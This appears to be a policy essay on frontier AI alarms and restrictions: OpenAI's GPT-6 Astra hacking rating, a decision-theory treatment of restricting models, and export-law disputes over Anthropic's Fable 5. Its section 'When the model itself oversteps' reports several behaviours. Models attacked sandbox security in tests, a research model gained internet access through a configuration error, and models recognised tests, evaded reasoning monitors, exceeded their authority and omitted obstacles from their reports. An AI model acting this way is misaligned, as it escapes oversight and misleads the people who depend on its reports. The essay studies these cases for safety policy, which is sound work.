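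OpenAI tightened security the same day. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened protection of its weights. It also began monitoring Astra's written reasoning for risky actions wherever the model worked as an agent. The framework requires safeguards at the Critical level even during development, so postponing the launch would not have been enough.

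The July break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra, had already made OpenAI more cautious. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not learn of the attack until a week after it happened.

The effects of the two alarms are hard to separate. OpenAI paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the break-in. It then held back its largest planned training run until August 28 while it improved security and gathered more evidence about how its models behaved. Some of this delay would probably have happened even if Astra had been no better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol.

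On September 1, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level. It based this partly on standard tests, but one of them, ExploitBench, turned out to be too easy. Astra scored 100% on the test, which consists of 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. OpenAI suspected that the model had learned about some of the flaws in training. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one it remembered.

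OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found two previously unknown flaws. Company experts then asked Astra to attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised the work but did not suggest ideas or tell the model where to look.

After 29 hours, Astra had broken out of the browser's protections and could run commands on the computer running it. The experts then noticed that this version of the browser lacked some of the official release's defences, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. In the operating system test, Astra took less than 12 hours to find a way to give an ordinary user's account full control.

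These results are much stronger evidence than August's preliminary tests. It is still debatable whether they satisfy the word "many" in OpenAI's definition, because the company described successful expert-led attacks on only one browser and one operating system. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and neither model solved any of its seven hardest challenges.

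Irregular and OpenAI may have used different targets or given the model different amounts of time, so their results do not necessarily conflict. Together, the results show that Astra was far more capable than its predecessor. It is less clear whether Astra met the exact wording of the Critical threshold. OpenAI was right to err on the side of caution, because the protections required by the rating would have been sensible even for a model slightly below the threshold.

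OpenAI did not delay the launch further after confirming the danger, because it believed the safeguards were now good enough. It released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, two days after declaring it Critical. Ordinary users got a version that refuses many hacking requests. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced security work, and OpenAI planned to expand access through its Daybreak Blue programme for defenders.

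The model refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who can try many jailbreaks may still find one that works, so OpenAI also relies on classifiers and account monitoring. The company warned that these protections would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

OpenAI kept the Critical rating for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. UK AISI placed the model among the most capable it had tested for hacking. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI planned to limit the least restricted version at launch to a smaller group approved under a separate programme, Daybreak Red.

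### When the model itself oversteps

A model's behaviour is harder to test than its abilities. A company can test whether a model is able to break into a browser by having it try. It can't as easily predict whether the model will stay within its instructions during days of unsupervised work, because violations may be rare or appear only in unusual circumstances.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused its own use of an internal model built for long tasks because of the model's behavior, and had later resumed using it. Because the model was internal, OpenAI could pause its use without disrupting customers. Resuming use showed that OpenAI was satisfied with the arrangements for using the model, but not that the original concern had been mistaken.

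After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI tried to test for such behaviour more directly. It gave models some of the hardest hacking tasks from the evaluation that had led to the break-in and placed tempting targets nearby, so that a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted such an attack in 56% of the tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

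This was a large improvement, but Astra may have recognised that it was being tested. On September 9, six days after publishing the model's safety report, OpenAI added a warning that finding no failures in its tests did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings. OpenAI had also found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to try, so developers can be less certain of its good behaviour than the test scores suggest.

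In another incident before the next release, a research model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access on September 20, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's later account. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This alarm needed little further confirmation because the model had crossed a boundary OpenAI had set.

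The company's decision later that month to pull the release of GPT-6.1 Astra is much harder to assess. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, described it as a response to security concerns. OpenAI gave a more specific explanation, saying that the model was not as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

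A model that exceeds its authority might delete files its user wanted to keep or try to access a system without permission. If it also gives a misleading account of its work, the user may not find out in time to limit the damage. OpenAI's stated reasons are therefore serious enough to justify a delay. But the company did not give a threshold that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed to meet or publish results showing how far short the model fell.

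OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to release the model. It was competing with Anthropic for business customers and, by November, was trying to raise money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. That makes it less likely that OpenAI invented a safety problem, although a company may also delay a model because it isn't good enough. For an agent, safety and quality overlap, since customers do not want one that ignores their instructions.

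In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cited the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra as evidence that the company would delay a model that needed more work. By then OpenAI required safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use) and a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to the public. It had also cut off live internet access during frontier training.

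OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of behaviour. Mowshowitz argued that similar scores meant the company was falling behind, because he expects newer models to need stronger safeguards and to make the tests more misleading. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for reporting these problems openly but saw no sign of a plan to restore visibility into the model.

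GPT-6.2 Astra was also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, which seems close to one of the two reasons OpenAI gave for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra may still have been much better than the abandoned version, so this does not prove that OpenAI lowered its standard. Without results for GPT-6.1 Astra, nobody outside the company can compare the two.

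### What became of each alarm

The table shows the status of each concern as of December 2026. "Confirmed" means later evidence supports the original concern, though not necessarily the company's response to it. "Unconfirmed" means the evidence is still too weak, but a better test could help. "Undecidable" means outsiders have no practical way to find out, because the developer has withheld the model or the results they need.

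| Alarm | Restriction | Later evidence | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4 might help novices make weapons** (May 2025) | ASL-3 safeguards from launch | Hong and colleagues' trial was too small to show or exclude a substantial benefit | **Unconfirmed.** No published test shows that Opus 4 crossed the threshold |
| **ChatGPT agent might help novices cause biological harm** (July 2025) | High safeguards from launch | The same trial; OpenAI now says that a much newer model meets the High threshold | **Unconfirmed** for ChatGPT agent. OpenAI still applies High safeguards to its latest models |
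| **Claude Mythos Preview could carry out serious cyberattacks** (April 2026) | Access for selected organisations only | It finished UK AISI's 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, with no active defenders | **Confirmed** for the ability, but not against well-defended networks. The public got Fable 5, with safeguards, instead |
| **GPT-6 Astra might be Critical in hacking** (August 2026) | Paused internal work, tighter security and limited access to hacking abilities | OpenAI's experts saw it break into a browser and an operating system; Irregular saw no success on fully hardened targets | **Confirmed** by OpenAI, though the outside evidence is mixed. The model is public, with its hacking abilities restricted |
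| **An internal OpenAI model behaved in worrying ways on long tasks** (disclosed July 2026) | OpenAI paused its use | OpenAI restored the model | **Unconfirmed.** The case rests on OpenAI's own account |
| **GPT-6.1 Astra might exceed its authority or misreport its work** (September 2026) | OpenAI cancelled the release | GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it in November, but OpenAI published no comparison between them | **Undecidable.** OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra |

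## When is it worth restricting a model on preliminary evidence?

Later evidence has confirmed two of the six alarms that developers raised about their own models. The people who imposed the restrictions didn't have that evidence, so they had to judge whether the danger was likely and serious enough to outweigh the drawbacks of restricting the model. Decision theory has a simple rule for this kind of choice, and most arguments about early alarms are about which numbers to put into it.

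### The basic rule

Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *L* the loss that a restriction would avert if it is, and *R* the cost of the restriction. A restriction is worth imposing when

*pL* > *R*

or, put another way, when *p* is greater than *R*/*L*. If a restriction costs $10 million and would avert a loss of $100 million, it is worthwhile once the danger is more than 10% likely.

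*A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) applies the same reasoning to factories. It recommends approving a process only if its probability of failure is no higher than the loss from a wrong rejection divided by the sum of the losses from a wrong rejection and a wrong approval. For an AI model, the loss from a needless restriction is *R*. The loss from wrongly leaving the model unrestricted is *L* − *R*, because restricting it would also have meant losing *R*. The ratio is then *R*/*L*, as before.

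The rule puts deaths, stolen data and lost work on one scale, and treats a 1% chance of losing $1 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $10 million. It also assumes that the restriction causes the same losses whether or not the danger is real, and that the only choices are to restrict the model now or never restrict it.

The probability *p* and the loss must also refer to the same danger. In June it was almost certain that Amazon's technique got past a safeguard in Fable 5, but much less certain that it gave users the full hacking ability of Mythos 5. The loss from the first was perhaps very small, while the loss from the second would be very large. Multiplying the probability of the first by the loss from the second would greatly exaggerate the danger.

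The claim should also specify the attacker's skill level, because a model that is useless to a novice may still save an expert weeks of work. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) points out that companies' thresholds often leave unclear whether the person using the model is a novice or an expert.

### What one alarm does to the probability

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model is dangerous after a test has raised an alarm. It requires three numbers: the probability before the test (the prior), the share of dangerous models the test flags, and the share of harmless models it flags.

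Suppose 5% of new models have a certain dangerous ability. The test catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous and the test flags 45 of those. It also flags 95 of the 950 harmless ones. That makes 140 alarms, of which 45 are correct, so

*p* = 45 / (45 + 95) ≈ 32%

The test is fairly accurate, but about two-thirds of its alarms are false because harmless models are much more common than harmful ones. If a second, independent test of the same quality also raises an alarm, the probability that the model is harmful rises to 81%. The table gives the results for two priors. All the numbers are hypothetical.

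| Prior | After one alarm | After two independent alarms | After one clean test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 32% | 81% | 0.6% |
| **1%** | 8% | 45% | 0.1% |

Two people who agree about the quality of a test can disagree about what its result means if they started with different estimates of the danger. After one alarm, an official who initially put the chance of danger at 5% will think it fairly likely, while a developer who put it at 1% will still think it unlikely.

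Two tests of the same model are seldom independent. The second tester may copy the first one's prompts, use the same flawed test files or make the same mistake about what other models can do. If the second test repeats a false alarm half the time, instead of 10% of the time, two alarms raise the probability to only 46%. If it always repeats the first test's result, the probability stays at 32%. Officials said five other companies had found the workaround in Fable 5, but those companies may not have worked independently.

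An alarm should change the decision only when *R*/*L* lies between the probability before the alarm and the probability after it. With a 5% prior, one alarm raises the probability to 32%, so *R*/*L* must lie between 5% and 32%. If the possible loss is so large that a 5% chance justifies a restriction, the model should have been restricted before the alarm. If the restriction has such large downsides that only a 50% chance would justify it, one alarm isn't enough.

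### Counting only the added harm

*L* is the harm that a restriction would prevent, which may be much less than the harm an attacker could do with the model. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) calculate expected harm by multiplying the number of attacks attempted each year by the chance that each succeeds and by the damage from each success. They then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI.

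Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 attacks a year, 2% succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If a jailbroken model raises the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises by $10 million, to $30 million. But if the criminals can reach 3% with another model, taking the first one offline prevents none of the added harm, even if the jailbreak works as the tester described. This was Anthropic's main argument about Amazon's demonstration, which other models reproduced in the company's own tests.

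*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools. Without that comparison, an evaluator can describe a model's capabilities but cannot tell what restricting it would achieve.

Counting only added harm faces a serious objection. If three companies offer equally dangerous models, withdrawing any one prevents almost nothing, because attackers can switch to the other two. Each company can use this argument to keep its model online, and together they leave the public with a danger that none would accept if it were the only provider. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) warn in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* raises the related worry that comparing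 each new model only with earlier AI can make intolerable risks seem normal.

The right comparison depends on what the decision-maker controls. Someone who can restrict only one model should compare it with the tools that would remain available. A government that can restrict all three models should count their combined harm. But even a government can do little about an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

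*L* also depends on who has access. Anterola and colleagues multiply the expected harm by a number that depends on how the model is released. The number is 1 for a model that the public can use through the developer's servers, lower for one that only vetted users can reach, and possibly above 1 for open weights, because users can copy the model and strip out its protections. Restricting a model to vetted users can therefore remove much of the expected harm while giving up only a fraction of what a full recall would.

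### Adding the cost to defenders

*R* includes the developer's lost sales and the work its customers can't do. If the model is good at finding software flaws, *R* also includes the attacks that defenders would have used it to prevent. The security experts who asked the government to lift the June order argued that the order had taken the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it", according to Cybersecurity Dive. In the rule's terms, they thought *L* was close to zero and *R* was not.

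Edgard Capdevielle, chief executive of the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that people should assume adversaries already have leading models or earlier ones that are almost as powerful. He argued that only defenders obey a restriction. If he is right, a restriction could increase the number of successful attacks. But he gave no evidence of what attackers had, and his assumption is unlikely to hold for the newest models. If attackers already had something as good as Mythos 5, defenders would gain much less from early access to it.

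Peter Swire, a law professor who works on privacy and cybersecurity, compared the dispute with the fight over encryption in the 1990s. Early that decade, the United States treated encryption products as munitions and tightly restricted their export, though the Clinton administration later loosened many of the controls. Encryption is mostly a defensive tool, while a model that finds flaws is useful to attackers as well as defenders. Swire told Scientific American that banks and operators of other essential services should check their own networks with the most capable AI available. A restriction that leaves vetted defenders with access, as the government allowed for Mythos 5 from June 26, can avoid much of the harm of keeping a model from them.

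How much a restriction disrupts users also explains why a developer may accept many false alarms in one setting and object to a single one in another. For Fable 5, Anthropic gave its classifiers a much larger safety margin than in any earlier launch, knowing that this would block many more harmless requests. A user whose request is blocked gets an answer from a weaker model instead, so each mistake causes little disruption and a low probability of harm is enough to justify the block. A recall affects every user and every request, so justifying one takes a much higher probability of harm.

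### Buying time with a short restriction

A decision-maker can also restrict a model for a short time, test it again and then decide. Suppose one alarm has raised the probability of a danger to 32%. If the danger is real, it will cause $4 million of harm a day. Keeping the model offline costs $1 million a day. The developer will replace the model in 90 days anyway. The review is a second, independent test of the same quality as the first, and it takes seven days. If the second test also raises an alarm, the model stays offline. Otherwise, it goes back online.

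| Choice | Cost of restriction | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Immediate recall for 90 days** | $90.0 million | $0 | $90.0 million |
| **Seven-day restriction with review** | $36.6 million | $10.7 million | $47.3 million |
| **No action** | $0 | $115.7 million | $115.7 million |

If the only choices were recall and no action, recall would be better, because its cost, *R*, is $90 million and the expected harm from no action, *pL*, is $115.7 million. The seven-day restriction has an expected cost of about half that of the recall. The seven days themselves cost $7 million, and the review has a 36% chance of raising a second alarm, which would keep the model offline for the other 83 days. If the review is clean, the probability of danger falls back to 5%, and the remaining expected harm comes from the chance that the test missed something.

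Most of the saving comes from the review. If the developer left the model online during the seven days and acted only on the review's result, the total would be $49.3 million, only slightly more than with the restriction. If any outage, however short, cost an extra $20 million because some customers left permanently, the seven-day restriction would cost $67.3 million, compared with $56.5 million for leaving the model online during the review.

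Restricting a model during a review makes most sense when the worst harm could come in the first few days, or when nobody yet depends on the model, so decision-makers should not do it for every review. Delaying a launch by a week disappoints people who were waiting, but that is less disruptive than a week's outage that interrupts work already under way.

Open weights change the calculation because the developer can't act on the review after publishing the model. With the same numbers, the expected cost is $115.7 million for publishing at once and $47.3 million for waiting a week for the review. The true gap would probably be larger, since open weights may expose more people to harm. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends the most intensive pre-release testing and an outside audit for open models that exceed the best closed ones. It considers a simplified evaluation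 enough for open models well below that level.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) describes a similar timing problem in emergencies. Measures such as containing or cutting off a system tend to be more effective and less costly when used early, but they are easier to improvise later. A government that wants to use short restrictions therefore needs testers, test files and a procedure ready before an alarm, or it will spend the seven days working out what to test.

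How much it is worth spending on a second test varies greatly between fields. *Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) examined decisions about new materials and toxic chemicals that the first test often could not settle. For materials, another measurement was worthwhile if it cost less than about 21% of the cost of a wrong decision. For toxic chemicals, the limit was about 1%. Running Amazon's requests on several other models would have cost almost nothing compared with recalling a product that Anthropic said had gone to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic had already made this kind of comparison between models by the night of the order, though officials had good reason to want their own.

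A review is useful only if its result could change the decision. If the second tester repeats the first test, the model spends a week offline and nobody learns anything. The restriction also needs an end date. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer apply. A restriction could likewise end on the seventh day unless reviewers renew it with reasons. People who want to keep the model offline would then have to justify doing so. Otherwise, they might let the restriction continue because lifting it feels riskier.

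### The case for precaution

Supporters of precaution argue that a mistaken release can be far worse than a mistaken restriction. In the most careful version of this argument, Koessler and colleagues recommend a margin of safety that grows with how serious and irreversible the harm would be, so that a risk of death gets a larger margin than a risk of injury.

They cite the Dutch nuclear industry, whose limit on the yearly probability of an accident falls much faster than the number of deaths rises. The limit is 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills 10 people, 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths, and 1 in a billion for 1,000. An accident that is ten times as deadly must therefore be a hundred times as rare, whereas the basic rule would require it to be only ten times as rare.

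The rule can accommodate this kind of precaution, because a decision-maker who is especially worried about large disasters can give them extra weight in *L*. The difficulty is deciding how much. If *L* is large enough, even a tiny probability of harm justifies a restriction, and since nobody can prove that a new model is harmless, every model would have to stay offline whether or not an evaluation had raised an alarm.

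Supporters also point out that tests can miss dangerous abilities. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how an evaluation can fail by leaving out an important ability, covering too few conditions, or testing parts of a system separately when the danger comes from their combination. Even a well-designed test can miss a rare success. If a model can complete an attack on 5% of attempts, ten attempts will all fail about 60% of the time, but an attacker who can make hundreds of attempts will probably succeed.

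Test results also depend on how much text testers let a model process. Anterola and colleagues would set a hacking threshold using UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network, which Mythos Preview completed in 3 of 10 attempts in April. They report that the model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts in a more recent evaluation. They also report that models got as much as 59% further when allowed to process ten times as much text, with no sign of the improvement levelling off. A model that fails every attempt may therefore succeed with a larger text allowance.

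These are good reasons to distrust a clean result, but they do not make alarms more credible. Suppose a test catches only 50% of dangerous models instead of 90%, and still wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. If a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous before testing, a clean result lowers that chance to 2.8%, compared with 0.6% for the better test, while an alarm raises it to only 21%, compared with 32% for the better test. Weak tests are therefore a reason to take general precautions, such as staged release for every highly capable model, but a poor reason to respond drastically to a particular alarm.

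The government's supporters also argued in June that attackers might act before anyone finished checking. Albergotti reported distillation as a possible danger of Chinese access to Mythos 5. A hostile government using the model could have collected its answers and trained another model to imitate them, and a later restriction could not have undone the copying. David Sacks argued that Anthropic had put keeping a consumer product online ahead of safety, despite its long insistence that safety must come first. When the harm would be quick and permanent, a short restriction is better than leaving the model online during a review. But there should still be some evidence that attackers have the jailbreak and that it gives them something new, because a restriction prevents no harm if the jailbreak is worthless.

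An official also told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in addressing vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust. Distrust is a reason for officials to run their own tests instead of relying on the company's. It may also raise *L* if they doubt that the company will repair the flaw promptly, but it does not make the jailbreak more powerful.

### The case for proportionality

Anthropic made the central argument for proportionality on the night of the shutdown. The company said that probably no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so recalling models over narrow jailbreaks "would essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

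If testers can find a narrow jailbreak in every model, finding one doesn't help distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, a 5% prior probability that a model is dangerous remains 5% after the alarm. Universal jailbreaks are much more informative because testers find them in some models but not in others. An alarm standard should therefore depend on what a jailbreak unlocks, not merely on whether one exists.

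Anthropic had an interest in a standard that its own product could meet. Its claim that releases would stop also assumes that the government would treat other developers the same way, and one order against one company doesn't establish that. Even so, a standard that officials would never apply to every company is hard to defend as a safety rule. Alex Stamos, who organised the experts' letter, told Axios (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026) that the government had set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research. If developers believe this, they may remove useful abilities from future models, a loss that estimates of the outage would not include.

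The cost of false alarms also adds up across models. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, suppose each alarm leads to a 90-day recall costing $90 million, and each real danger would have caused $360 million of harm. With a 5% prior, the 140 recalls cost $12.6 billion, and 95 of them are unnecessary. The other 45 prevent $16.2 billion of harm, so the policy is worthwhile even though most of its recalls are mistakes. With a 1% prior, the 108 recalls cost $9.7 billion and prevent only $3.2 billion of harm.

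A high rate of false alarms therefore does not prove that a policy is too cautious. Critics also need to show that the alarms do more harm than they prevent. Frequent false alarms may do further harm if people start to ignore warnings, and *R* should include that harm too.

Other industries use a compromise between the two positions. Under a British principle called "as low as reasonably practicable", some risks are unacceptable whatever it costs to reduce them. Below that level, a company must keep reducing the risk until the cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. In the rule's terms, the company must accept a restriction even if *R* is somewhat larger than *pL*, but not if it is many times larger. Koessler and colleagues note that critics find the principle vague and think it encourages harmful caution. But it does require both sides to compare costs, which prevents developers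 from refusing a cheap safeguard because the danger is unproven and governments from justifying an extreme measure by pointing to a small chance of harm.

The June order fits neither case well. Officials could not have known on June 12 everything that later tests would show, so judging them only by the outcome would be unfair. If they thought there was a moderate chance that Amazon's technique unlocked much more than the paper demonstrated, restricting Fable 5 for a few days while government testers tried the technique on harder code would have been defensible. Taking the model away with no clear condition for its return is much harder to justify.

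### When nobody knows the numbers

The rule is least useful when nobody can estimate *p* or *L*. Koessler and colleagues explain that this is common in AI because there have been few incidents to learn from and the worst ones would be rare. The information is also divided between developers, who know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which know more about hostile groups and the weak points of a country's infrastructure. Neither can estimate the risk well without the other.

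How likely a danger must be to justify a restriction depends on uncertain estimates of harm. The central estimates by Anterola and colleagues imply that public access to a model with Mythos Preview's hacking ability would add roughly $67 billion of harm a year, or about $1.3 billion a week. If a week's restriction cost $100 million, it would be worthwhile if the danger was at least about 8% likely. But these figures are based on an estimate of global harm from cybercrime, which could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. At the low end, the danger would have to be about 39% likely to justify the restriction, and at the high end only about 4%. A single alarm that raised the probability to 32% would therefore justify the restriction under the central estimate but not under the lowest one.

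Even that range is too narrow, because it leaves out the uncertainty in their other inputs, which they chose for illustration. In biology, they judged the evidence too thin to propose any number. A developer facing a possible biological danger can still use the rule to see what a decision depends on, but the evidence doesn't support a precise answer.

A decision-maker can avoid estimating *p* by calculating how likely the danger would have to be to justify the restriction, then judging whether the evidence plausibly supports a probability that high. If a two-day delay costs $2 million and the possible loss is $1 billion, a probability of 0.2% is enough, so people who disagree about the exact risk may still agree to the delay. The method fails when the required probability falls in the middle of the range people find plausible, or when someone can justify any restriction by imagining a larger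 catastrophe.

Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk estimates to inform decisions but not to determine them. They would use the estimates mainly to set capability thresholds in advance, because it is easier to test what a model can do than to predict the harm it will cause. Setting a threshold still requires choosing how much risk to accept, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that evaluations can build in that choice without anyone stating it. The *Singapore Consensus* calls for better ways to measure AI risk, partly so that developers could use smaller safety margins.

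Even with better measurement, people would disagree about how much risk is acceptable, because that depends on their values. Koessler and colleagues found that limits on the yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion across industries and countries. Regulators with good data and long experience have differed by a factor of 100,000, so AI developers and governments are unlikely to settle the question with a formula.

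The people who supply the numbers also have reasons to skew them. A developer that wants to release a model will be tempted to choose a low *p*, and an agency that would be blamed for an attack will be tempted to choose a high one. Koessler and colleagues suggest involving outside assessors and splitting the estimate into parts. For a biological attack, different people could estimate how much a model helps with coming up with the idea, acquiring materials and releasing the agent. No assessor would then know how their answer affected the final decision, so it would be harder for them to choose an answer that produced the result they wanted.

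## What may governments restrict, and how can a developer object?

As the Commerce Department reads US export law, the officials who judged Fable 5 too dangerous in June could act without approval from a court or another department. They used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a certain kind of export, with immediate effect. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the department had often sent such letters to stop American companies from supplying chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, but had never used one to cut off every foreigner.

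### The legal basis of the June order

The letter cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a military-intelligence regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

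Both grounds require an export, but under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as one. If an Indian engineer on a work visa reads controlled chip designs in a California office, the law treats the designs as exported to India. The rule doesn't cover releases to U.S. citizens or permanent residents.

The department applied the same reasoning to the use of a model over the internet. A customer whose own software sent prompts to Fable 5 could therefore have a compliance problem each time a foreign employee used that software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to check their sales tools, coding tools and automated agents for hidden connections to the model.

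### Why lawyers doubt that using a model is an export

Fable 5 users send prompts and get answers, while the model stays on the developer's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this a "release" of the model is "a considerable stretch", because the user never sees the weights, the design or the source code. In a 2016 rule, the department explained that potential access to a technology is not a release, and that even seeing an item briefly may not be one.

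The department had also given companies more direct assurances. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls as long as no technology or source code was transferred. All three were still on the department's website in late June.

In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, takes this as a sign that existing law does not cover such use. The bill weakens the department's position but does not settle the question, since legislators sometimes pass a law only to remove doubt.

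The letter's scope is even harder to defend. The military-intelligence regulation covers a limited set of countries, but Lutnick required a licence for foreigners of every nationality. Anthropic could not serve a programmer in Canada because an intelligence officer in China might misuse the same model.

The government has some good replies. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless (2026) points out that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a leading AI model is the sort of dual-use capability they exist to govern. The department could also argue that access counts as release because users can copy a model's abilities by distillation. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of doing this, so it would find it hard to dismiss the danger.

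Harvard Law Review answers the distillation argument by comparing models to ordinary software. Skilled programmers can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, but the deemed-export rule expressly excludes finished programs. If the chance of slow and difficult copying does not make a program a controlled release, it is hard to see why it should make a model one.

Rozenshtein offers the government a more promising argument. Export rules define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items, so an answer containing a working cyberattack might itself be controlled technology, and the user receives that answer. But this argument covers only dangerous answers, and the June order also stopped foreigners from using Fable 5 for harmless tasks such as formatting a spreadsheet. To justify a ban that broad, the department would have to show that the safeguards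 were too weak to block dangerous answers. The legal dispute would then depend on how much Amazon's technique unlocked, which is also the unsettled question in the technical dispute.

The department's authority over the weights is much stronger, because they are a copy of the technology itself. But a control on the weights alone would not have affected ordinary users. Rozenshtein notes that it would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

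Other laws fit no better. Sanctions law lets the Treasury restrict some cloud services, but Congress has barred it from restricting "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could instead publish a temporary control that describes in technical terms the models it is worried about. Developers could then check their models against the description.

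R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls are the wrong tool for software because they work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as serial numbers on equipment. This objection is stronger against controls on software people can download. Fable 5 had a chokepoint in Anthropic's own service, which the company switched off within hours.

### What officials told Congress

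Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, defended the process at a House hearing in July. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licences, but he testified that an "is informed" letter does not need their formal approval. According to S&P Global, he said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call. When a member asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he said such assessments were CAISI's job.

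His explanation covers "is informed" letters in general, but Lutnick had also relied on the law on emerging technologies. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had asked him about that law in a June 18 letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that, they wrote, the 2018 Act requires before it identifies an emerging technology.

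Their other questions are a good list of what a developer needs to know to contest an order. They asked what evidence showed a risk of military-intelligence use, who had run the tests, and whether other public models had the same ability. They also asked whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem, what would lead the department to lift the order, and who would decide.

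### The lawsuit by a Fable 5 customer

While Anthropic negotiated, its customer Legion LegalTech sued. Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On June 23 it asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order, and The Next Web (2026) reported that the company also planned to seek an injunction to block enforcement in the meantime. Legion claimed that the department had gone beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were protected informational materials.

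The claim about exceeding the Act was the natural one to make because the Act exempts export-control decisions from the law courts normally use to review federal agencies. A challenger therefore generally has to show that the department exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution, not just that the evidence was thin or the decision unreasonable. The department's rules let companies appeal many of its export decisions, but the appeal goes to the under secretary in charge of export controls, who in June was Kessler.

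Legion dropped the case after foreign users got their access back, so no court ruled on whether the order was lawful. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, as saying the real issue was whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". She was speaking for her client, and the government says it did have evidence. A restriction that lasts 18 days will usually end before a judge can rule on it, so the department could send a similar letter to another developer without a court having examined the first.

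### The executive order of June 2

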